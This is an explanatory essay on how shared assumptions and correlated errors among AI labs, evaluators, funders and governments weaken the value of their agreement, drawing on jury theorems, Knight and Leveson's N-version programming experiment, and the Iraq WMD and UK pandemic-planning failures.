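# Shared assumptions among AI labs, funders and governments

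## What it means for separate organisations to share an assumption

The companies that build advanced AI systems assess how dangerous those systems are. Outside evaluators also test some of them, charitable foundations fund much of the safety research, and several governments have set up institutes that run their own tests. People often treat these bodies as separate checks on one another, like the bookkeeper, auditor and tax office that each look at a firm's accounts. If a company declares a new model unlikely to help anyone carry out a serious attack, and its outside evaluator, the foundation that funds the evaluator and a government institute all agree, how many separate checks has the claim passed?

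The four organisations probably provide fewer than four independent checks. Foundations do not usually examine models, so this one has most likely read the evaluator's report and believed it. If the evaluator and the institute both used test questions that the company wrote, they have confirmed that the company ran its test properly and reported the score honestly. That is useful, but nobody has checked whether the test measures the danger. An evaluator that wrote its own test, based on a different idea of how an attack would happen, would add a second independent check. The count therefore depends on how each organisation reached its opinion, which a list of names does not show.

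### The organisations

The leading labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They hold the models, usually study what a model can do earlier and for longer than anyone else, and in most cases choose which outsiders may test it before release.

Outside evaluators test those models or review the labs' own evidence about them. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete without help. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users. Much of the money for work of this kind comes from philanthropic funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

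Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Governments themselves write the rules, buy AI systems and negotiate with other governments. Most governments can examine a model only through an institute or by asking the lab.

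### Four terms and a walk in the hills

Four friends plan a walk, and each checks a different weather app. All four apps forecast a dry day, so the friends leave their coats at home and choose the exposed ridge route. None of them knows that the four apps get their data from the same forecasting centre.

A *shared premise* is a belief on which several people or organisations base their plans, whether or not each has tested it, such as a forecast that the day will be dry. The term is not a criticism, since the forecast may be excellent. Organisations can also share a premise without much confidence in it. A household can insure against fire without expecting one, and a government can prepare for a danger its officials think unlikely, so two bodies with the same plan may hold different beliefs about the odds.

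*Correlated error* is the tendency of several judges to be wrong about the same things at the same time. Suppose four weather apps are each right nine days in ten, and all go wrong on the same days. When their forecasts match, they are right nine days in ten, no more often than a single app. Matching forecasts would be far more reliable if the apps went wrong on different days.

*Common-mode failure* means one cause that disables several safeguards or organisations at once. For example, a walker who forgot a coat can usually borrow a friend's spare, but not if the same forecast persuaded everyone to leave their spares at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 safety and security glossary uses "common cause failure" for any case in which a single event or cause makes two or more components fail, and "common mode failure" only for cases in which they also fail in the same way.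 Organisations seldom fail in the same way, so the wider sense suits them better. According to the glossary, a fault in a backup system may also stay hidden until somebody needs the backup. A mistaken belief can also stay hidden for years if nothing exposes it.

The idea matters to AI because no known technique guarantees that an AI system will do no harm. Developers therefore combine several techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails, a strategy called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that this strategy works only if the techniques do not all fail in the same circumstances. If they did, the extra layers would add no protection. The same condition applies when a lab, an evaluator and an institute serve as successive safeguards.

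*Strategic monoculture* is a state in which most actors follow the same strategy, so a flaw in it affects them all. It differs from a shared premise because organisations can believe the same thing and act differently. The four friends, for example, could have trusted the same forecast and still taken different routes. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants only one crop can lose its whole harvest to a single pest.

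How much harm a monoculture does is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines the question in hiring, using a mathematical model of decision-makers who choose among candidates with imperfect information. It shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of the group's decisions even when it is more accurate for each user than the alternatives. This loss can occur in ordinary operation, without any outside shock. By the same reasoning, having every lab adopt the best available safety test may not be best for the labs as a group.

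Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried, and they caution against relying on the comparison with crops. A common complaint is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. They reply that the number of jobs, and so the number of people left without one, stays the same, and that the runner-up at one firm may well rank first among the remaining applicants at the next. They add that a single algorithm may be easier to inspect for bias than the combined results of many.

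That reply applies only partly to AI risk. A fixed number of jobs limits how many applicants a shared algorithm can shut out, but there is no such limit on how many dangers developers will overlook. The point about inspection does apply, since critics can find and correct a safety standard that everyone uses. Hedden and Raghavan also accept one objection to monoculture, the one most relevant to organisations judging a risk. Using a variety of methods draws on more information than using a single method of the same quality, and explores unfamiliar options that the single method would pass over. They argue that a single method combining all the others could do as well or better, but they doubt that anyone could build it in practice.

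### Five ways in which agreement arises

Organisations sometimes agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, as when astronomers in different countries predict the same eclipse. Such agreement supports the premise only through the evidence behind it, so four organisations that have read the same experiment still have only one experiment's worth of evidence. Their care and competence don't add to it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a woman called Dawn who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people tell it by the way a chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken female and the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker who knows only this should consider the two answers about equally likely, because one of two equally good methods has failed on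 this chicken, and the number of people using a method has no bearing on which one failed. Similarly, when every AI developer uses the same test, the number of developers who agree on the result doesn't make it more likely to be right.

Agreement can also come from one common source. Barnett's simpler example is a student who peeks at three classmates' answers in a logic exam and finds that two agree and one differs. The majority answer seems more likely to be right until the student remembers seeing one of the two copy from the other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

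In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in one field grow more alike even as the people who run them try to change them. Consultants are part of the answer, and *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) gives an example. When the New York public television station WNET ran short of money, its consultants recommended a more top-down structure of the kind they had spread elsewhere, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

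The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that copying is not always worthless, and Barnett grants much of what she says. A student who checks a neighbour's working before copying it adds a little work of her own. Even a student who only checks that the neighbour is good at logic adds some evidence about the neighbour. A government institute that adopts a lab's conclusion after going through the lab's data also adds something. How much it adds depends on how carefully it checked the data and whether it could have reached a different conclusion.

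Selection produces agreement without anyone changing their mind. If a foundation funds people who already think a danger is serious, and an institute recruits from among them, the two will agree about the danger from the start. Goldman points out that ordinary credentials work somewhat like this, since senior members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the senior members consider fundamental. This is not a problem in chemistry, where the methods have a long record of success that outsiders can check. In a young field with few settled results, an outsider may learn little more from a credential than that its holder agrees with the people who awarded it. DiMaggio and Powell describe a related effect of professions, which staff strengthen when they move between employers and bring their working habits with them.

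Shared incentives can make organisations say the same thing even when some of their staff privately doubt it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care about their reputation in the labour market. Under certain conditions, such a manager does best to copy other managers' investments and ignore his own good information, even though society loses by it, because a mistake is easier to excuse when others made it too. The ignored information stays private, so an outsider who sees ten organisations agree cannot tell that four of them had reasons to think otherwise.

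Finally, rules can impose agreement. WNET depended partly on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, and it had strong reason not to upset its critics in Washington. A law, a contract or the terms of a grant can put similar pressure on a developer or an evaluator. Such rules govern conduct, which is a poor guide to belief. If a lab tests for a danger because a regulator demands it, its testing doesn't show whether its own scientists expect that danger.

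Of the five, only shared good evidence gives an outsider further reason to accept the premise, and the outsider should count that evidence once. By Goldman's test, a second opinion adds weight only if its holder was more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. A disciple, a recruit chosen for his views, a manager guarding his reputation and a firm under orders would all have agreed whether or not the claim was true. These are pure cases, and how far partial overlap lowers the count has to be calculated. The premise may still be true, and someone who discovers the copying should go back to believing whatever the original evidence supports.

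In practice the five mix. An evaluator may have hired half its staff from the lab whose model it tests and still run an experiment that could embarrass the lab. Such an experiment deserves full weight as evidence, regardless of the hiring.

### Five questions to ask of a shared premise

Anyone who meets a belief that labs, funders and governments all seem to hold can ask the following.

1. Who holds it? Phrases such as "the field believes" hide the answer. Budgets, test plans and published rules are better evidence than signatures on a statement, because an organisation can sign a warning about a danger and spend nothing on it.

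2. How did they come to hold it? Barnett offers a handy guide here. If an outsider who knew one organisation's view could have predicted the other's with certainty, the two opinions are worth only as much as one.

3. Who dissents, and on what grounds? A dissenter inside the group is some evidence that membership does not depend on the belief. Counting heads on each side settles little, for the reasons that Goldman gives, but a dissenter may have data or an objection that the majority has never considered.

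4. Has anyone tested it? The test has to be one that could have gone against the premise. Many beliefs about AI concern events that have not happened yet, and for some of them no decisive test exists. Such a belief may still be reasonable, but its holders ought to describe it as a forecast.

5. If it is false, what has gone to the wrong place? The answer may be money, or the working years of a few hundred specialists, or a law aimed at the wrong danger. Some false premises merely waste effort. Others leave a danger with nobody watching it, because each organisation assumed that the agreed list of dangers was complete.

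## How much agreement among experts proves

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. His theorem is still the usual starting point for calculating how strongly agreement supports a conclusion. It assumes the voters are independent, which is the condition most in doubt when a lab, its evaluator and a government institute agree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

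Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, meaning that learning whether some of them were right doesn't change the probability that the others were. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

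A majority's accuracy rises quickly as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average, about 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and chance alone seldom reduces that number to 50.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all 101 copied one source, which is right 60% of the time. If they did, their vote is really one opinion, and it is also right 60% of the time. The majority's overall chance of being right is then halfway between 98% and 60%, or about 79%. Someone who assumed independence would expect the majority to be wrong one time in fifty, but it would be wrong about one time in five.

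In this example, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a split of 61 to 40. Voters this accurate almost never all agree when they judge for themselves, so a unanimous vote would nearly always mean they had copied an answer, which would be right 60% of the time. A split of 61 to 40 could come only from voters who judged for themselves, and the majority answer would then be almost certainly right if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

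People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Dietrich and Spiekermann, lists several causes that can affect many votes at once: evidence everyone has seen, concepts and methods everyone learned, and even heat or noise in the room. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove these shared causes.

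One repair is to require voters' judgments to be independent only after the causes they share are held fixed. For example, jurors' mistakes may be unrelated apart from the influence of a witness they all heard. But some witnesses are convincing liars, and in those cases most jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem requires only that voters meet helpful evidence at least as often as equally misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better under this condition, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty, equal to the chance that the evidence is helpful plus half the chance that it points neither way.

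Suppose a group of experts all rely on the same evidence. In eight cases out of ten the evidence is good, and each expert judges correctly 70% of the time. In the other two it is misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. Any one expert is then right in 62% of all cases. If their judgments were independent, a majority of 101 such experts would be right more than 99% of the time. Because they share the same evidence, the majority is right 80% of the time, and only better evidence could raise that figure, since even a million experts would do no better.

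Experts' opinions can be correlated without anything having gone wrong. When experts discuss a question, they hear about each other's sources, so their opinions become more alike, but each expert also draws on more sources than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as discussion moving diversity from the group into its members. A panel that has argued for months over a joint report on AI may therefore hold better opinions than it began with, even though fewer of them are independent.

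### The effective number of opinions

Experts are often asked for a number, such as a date or a probability, and a simple formula gives the information lost when their answers are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, called the *effective number of opinions*.

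Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions, and each expert's errors have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). Any two experts' errors have the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the experts' average, add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by *n*²:

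variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent experts has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. As *n* grows, *m* rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 4 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
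|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit exists because each error has a shared part and a personal part, and averaging cancels only the personal parts. If each expert is typically off by 10 points, the average of 100 independent experts is typically off by 1 point. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about 5.5 points. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly, even with few sources. At a correlation of 0.3, the first four experts provide most of the benefit that any number could.

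By the same algebra, doubling the 100 experts to 200 of the same kind raises the effective number by less than 0.1. Adding one equally good expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1, to about 4.3, but only if she gets nearly a quarter of the total weight. In a plain average of all 101, she gets 1% and makes almost no difference.

The formula rests on assumptions that real groups meet only roughly. Experts differ in skill, and some pairs' errors are more correlated than others. Clemen and Winkler allowed for a more general pattern of errors, but focused on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which they thought would often be a reasonable approximation. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) later gave a more intuitive explanation of their formula. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every expert is always too optimistic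 by the same amount, ρ does not capture that bias, and the formula makes the group look more accurate than it is.

It is harder to estimate ρ, the correlation between the experts' errors. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since two excellent forecasters may agree nearly all the time simply because both are usually close to the truth. Separating shared skill from shared error requires a record of questions whose answers are now known, and nobody has such a record for whether advanced AI will escape human control. Readers therefore have to guess ρ, and depending on its value, a joint statement on AI with a hundred signatures could be worth nine independent opinions or fewer than two.

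### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers could measure shared error by running programs on inputs with known answers. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. By the mid-1980s the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 relied on two separately written programs, as did some Swedish railway signals. Predictions of how reliable such systems would be usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

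*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar reflections against fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

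Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer with limited precision. Neither mistake came from the specification. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and students at universities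 on opposite sides of the country made the same mistakes. The most likely cause is that some parts of the problem are hard in a way that leads different people to the same wrong answer.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics complained that students had written the programs casually, as a class project, without the disciplined process that the technique requires. They thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few and a six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where they found hardly any identical faults.

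Knight and Leveson had good answers to most of these objections. Their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that published comparable figures. The critics' specification was longer because it dictated the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The strongest reply came from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. Knight and Leveson report that it also found failures that were not independent. The objection about students is harder to dismiss, since all these experiments used them. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, or, as Knight and Leveson suggest, their mistakes might be less random and so more alike.

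They never claimed that voting was useless. According to figures in their reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Correlated opinions can therefore be useful, but they reduce error much less than multiplying the individual error rates would suggest. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led paper, makes the general point in its abstract that the benefit of extra versions depends on how far their design faults show up as independent failures.

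Independence cannot be measured directly for very rare disasters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish it at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the question has returned because language models have made programs cheap enough that people are again producing many versions of one specification. Versions written by a single model would share its training, a common cause of error that Knight and Leveson's students did not have.

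### Goldman, Coady and Lackey on copied opinions

Philosophers have argued about the narrower question of whether agreement from someone who relies on another expert adds any evidence. Goldman's argument in *Experts* uses Bayes's rule. Under this rule, a listener multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the expert would be to endorse it if it were true than if it were false.

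If a claim has even odds of being true, and an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds by four and makes the claim 80% likely. If a second person would agree with her 90% of the time whether or not she was right, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9, or one, and the claim stays at 80%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who agreed with her only 40% of the time, regardless of the truth, would also add nothing. If the second person would instead agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and makes the claim 86% likely. Agreement from a fully independent expert as reliable as she is would make it 94% likely.

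A second expert's opinion can add evidence without being fully independent of the first, and Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have seen the event or run an experiment himself. Or he may have heard the first expert's reasons and found that they held up against objections she had missed. Goldman allows that a layperson can often presume some independence among scientists, and that near-unanimity may then be persuasive. He is much more doubtful about relying on the number of experts on each side when opinion is closely divided. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he says, he would still not tell a layperson to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on their opinion leaders.

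Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replies to Goldman that dependent opinions are not in general worthless. He agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. If Coady is right, hearing a rumour from a fourth person may sometimes be a reason to believe it, for instance if people tend to pass on only the rumours they find credible.

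Jennifer Lackey goes further and, as Barnett explains, rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no evidence, at least for people who are equally well informed and equally capable. Other philosophers had treated that principle as beyond dispute. Her argument starts with someone who checks before copying a source and so adds a little evidence. She agrees that someone who repeats a source without any checking adds nothing, but she thinks this is because doing so is irrational, so that person is no longer the source's equal. She also denies that an opinion carries more weight the more independent it is.

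Barnett answers that this depends on what "equal" means. Two students can get the same score in mathematics, one by reasoning soundly and the other by making pairs of errors that cancel out. They are equally accurate but not equally rational. A parrot is exactly as accurate as its source, so if accuracy is the standard, only the parrot's dependence on its source can explain why its agreement adds no evidence. The case of Dawn and the chicken is stronger, because nobody in it copies anybody and the millions still don't outweigh her.

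That case seems to refute Lackey's stronger claim, because responsible, rational people can share a source of error without knowing it. Her point about checking still holds, and it can be expressed in Goldman's odds, because a careful reader who would have caught a mistake is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

None of this shows how much a given degree of dependence damages a group's judgement. The same gap exists in a related debate about whether disagreement among philosophers should make people sceptical of philosophical views. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* argues that neither side had estimated this damage, and uses jury theorems to begin doing so.

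### When correlation lowers the risk

In the examples so far, correlation has only done harm because the group goes wrong only when several of its members do. Suppose an AI system has four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and an accident happens only if all four fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one cause disables all of them, the chance is 10%, a thousand times higher.

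Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one disaster is enough to ruin everyone. If the labs' failures are independent, the chance that all four avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, either all four labs fail or none do, and the chance of disaster is only 10%.

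Some writers on AI safety forums have concluded from this that the world is lucky the leading labs build AI in much the same way. They argue that if the shared method is safe, every lab is safe, whereas four different methods would create four separate chances for something to go wrong and give safety researchers four kinds of system to understand. Their argument also implies that a lab trying an unusual design may add more to the total risk than a more advanced lab that follows the usual one.

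The arithmetic is correct and leaves a lot of room for error, because a shared design would lose its advantage only if it were more than three times as dangerous as each of the separate ones. The case for a shared design is stronger if having every safety researcher work on it makes it safer. The other three labs would also learn something about their own systems from a near miss at one lab, if they heard about it in time.

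But this argument holds only if the first disaster is final. Suppose instead that the world can recover from one lab's failure but not from four at once. An average of 0.4 labs fail whether or not the failures are correlated, but all four fail together 0.01% of the time if the labs are independent and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If the safe labs' systems could help contain the dangerous one, variety would be better. Whether the world could recover from one lab's failure depends on how fast and how widely the failure would spread, which nobody knows.

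A shared recipe is also unlikely to produce perfect correlation. Two labs can train similar models and still differ in how well they guard those models and what they let the models do, so the true figure would lie between 10% and 34%. If there were an even chance of either extreme, it would be 22%.

Even if the whole argument is right, it should be applied only to the systems. The people who check those systems are like the four safeguards, because a danger gets through only if all of them miss it. If every lab builds the same kind of model, evaluators can still examine it in several different ways, and they have more reason to, since any flaw they all miss will be in every lab's product.

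## Iraqi weapons and pandemic influenza as shared assumptions that proved wrong

Most forecasts about advanced AI cannot be checked yet, but two older shared beliefs can. In 2002 American and allied intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In the 2010s the British authorities believed that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic. Official inquiries later established what these organisations believed and why, and what was true.

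### What American intelligence concluded about Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's programs for weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, a team of investigators called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for such weapons.

| | The October 2002 estimate | Main evidence | What the investigators found |
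|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade | Purchases of aluminium tubes | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | One informant | Iraq apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | Satellite photographs of lorries at ammunition depots | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |

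The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in July 2004. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, followed in 2005, drawing on the Senate's work and on Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, shows step by step how the agencies came to agree.

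### One informant and several governments

The claim about biological weapons rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's branch for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service circulated almost 100 of his reports about mobile factories. Until March 2004, the Germans refused the CIA's requests to question him.

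People at each stage left the checking to somebody else. Officials at the Defense HUMINT Service saw their job as passing on information and thought analysts should decide whether Curveball was credible. The analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically plausible but could not judge whether he had seen what he described. A CIA division chief recalled a German official telling him over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the same claim.

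Support from other governments added little, because they were all judging one man's story and at least two of those that vouched for Curveball had private doubts. At a meeting in 2001, all the participating intelligence services judged the core of his reporting reliable. Another service that received his reports told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, yet it continued to back him officially. The German official at the lunch reportedly warned that his own service would deny its doubts in public to avoid embarrassment.

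The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. Three other informants had each mentioned such facilities in one report. The Defense HUMINT Service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, which went into the estimate. Another withdrew his story after the war. The WMD Commission noticed a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports on one topic looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

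Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could check it. He claimed he was present when an accident at a mobile factory killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there.

### How the premise shaped the evidence

Analysts believed Curveball's reports partly because the reports matched what they already expected. Before the Gulf War of 1991, intelligence agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. Inspectors also found a nuclear programme much larger than any agency had suspected. Analysts did not want to be fooled again, so they came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

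For example, satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile factories used. Analysts set the photographs aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. A CIA memorandum attributed years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors to the factories being well hidden, an explanation that kept any failed search from counting as evidence that the weapons did not exist.

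Satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, after an internal study recommended the increase. The analysts who interpreted the photographs did not know how much coverage had grown, so when they saw more lorries at ammunition depots, they concluded that Iraq was moving more chemical munitions. Much of the apparent rise in activity may have come from the extra photographs.

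The premise also affected which evidence reached the analysts. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such statements as disinformation. The officers also often worked from requests designed to confirm the prevailing view. Even an open-minded analyst would therefore have seen a biased sample of reports.

### The dissenters on the aluminium tubes

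In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Department of Energy.

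The US Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made CIA analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. The Army experts were wrong, but they were using their own expertise, not simply repeating the CIA's view. At the meeting to agree the estimate, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery also sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Their votes gave the centrifuge theory a majority, although they had no special knowledge of centrifuges.

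Only the State Department's bureau rejected the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy accepted it for other reasons, including purchases of magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Most agencies gave those uranium reports little weight and relied on the tubes. Nearly all the agencies therefore supported the conclusion but disagreed about the evidence for it. Their agreement gave less support than separate arguments normally would, because all the agencies had the same history of Iraqi deception in mind and most of the purchases had possible civilian or conventional military uses.

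The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for rockets. The CIA had thought the tubes' specifications too exact for rockets. The investigators found that engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their superiors and had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate.

### Britain's two scenarios for infectious disease

British pandemic planning went wrong even though nobody had fabricated the evidence. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes planners who had sound evidence about influenza but relied on it too widely. Flu had caused repeated pandemics, including one that killed about 228,000 people in Britain from 1918 to 1920. After a mild flu pandemic in 2009, the Department of Health wrote a flu strategy in 2011 that was still in force when Covid-19 arrived. Officials believed they could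 adapt it to other respiratory diseases.

The national risk assessment, which the strategy was meant to address, described two infectious disease scenarios. In the 2019 version, a flu pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make about half the population ill, while a new infectious disease would kill 200 and cause 2,000 other casualties. Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. Neither scenario described a new disease that could spread as widely as flu. The expert committee behind the SARS figures had warned that it could not estimate how likely or how severe other outbreaks would be, but planners used the figures without that caution.

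This common planning scenario had a similar effect to a common source. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could each have chosen a different approach, but all three adopted the 2011 strategy. Wales had no national risk register of its own, and Northern Ireland adapted the UK-wide assessment. The four governments' plans therefore had the same gap. Despite this gap, an international index published in 2019 ranked Britain among the best-prepared countries, but Hallett points out that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

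The scenario also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this assumption was a much bigger error than choosing flu over a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it in place. But his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, "half" agreed. If they are right, adding a coronavirus scenario would not have been enough, since planners could have assumed that its spread was inevitable too.

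### Exercises, foreign experience and groupthink

Officials had been receiving evidence against both assumptions since 2003. That year, an exercise based on SARS drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency recorded that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. SARS was easier to trace than Covid-19 because people without symptoms did not spread it widely, but its containment showed that a respiratory epidemic could sometimes be stopped.

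Two exercises in 2016 repeated parts of the warning. Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Exercise Cygnus rehearsed a severe flu pandemic and showed that Britain could not cope with the extreme demands of one, so the country was not fully ready even for the disease it had planned for. Hallett found that the 2011 strategy did not reflect any later exercise. Britain set up a programme for dangerous infections after the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, but its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

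Places that had suffered from earlier coronaviruses prepared differently. Taiwan set up a permanent epidemic command centre after SARS. After one returning traveller started a large hospital outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea strengthened its contact-tracing powers and made it easier to approve new tests in an emergency. Both contained the first wave of Covid-19 without a national lockdown. Border controls and the early use of masks also helped, so the comparison cannot show how much of their success came from planning for a disease other than influenza. Hancock told the Inquiry that he had "no idea" why the British strategy had ignored the approach of countries affected by SARS.

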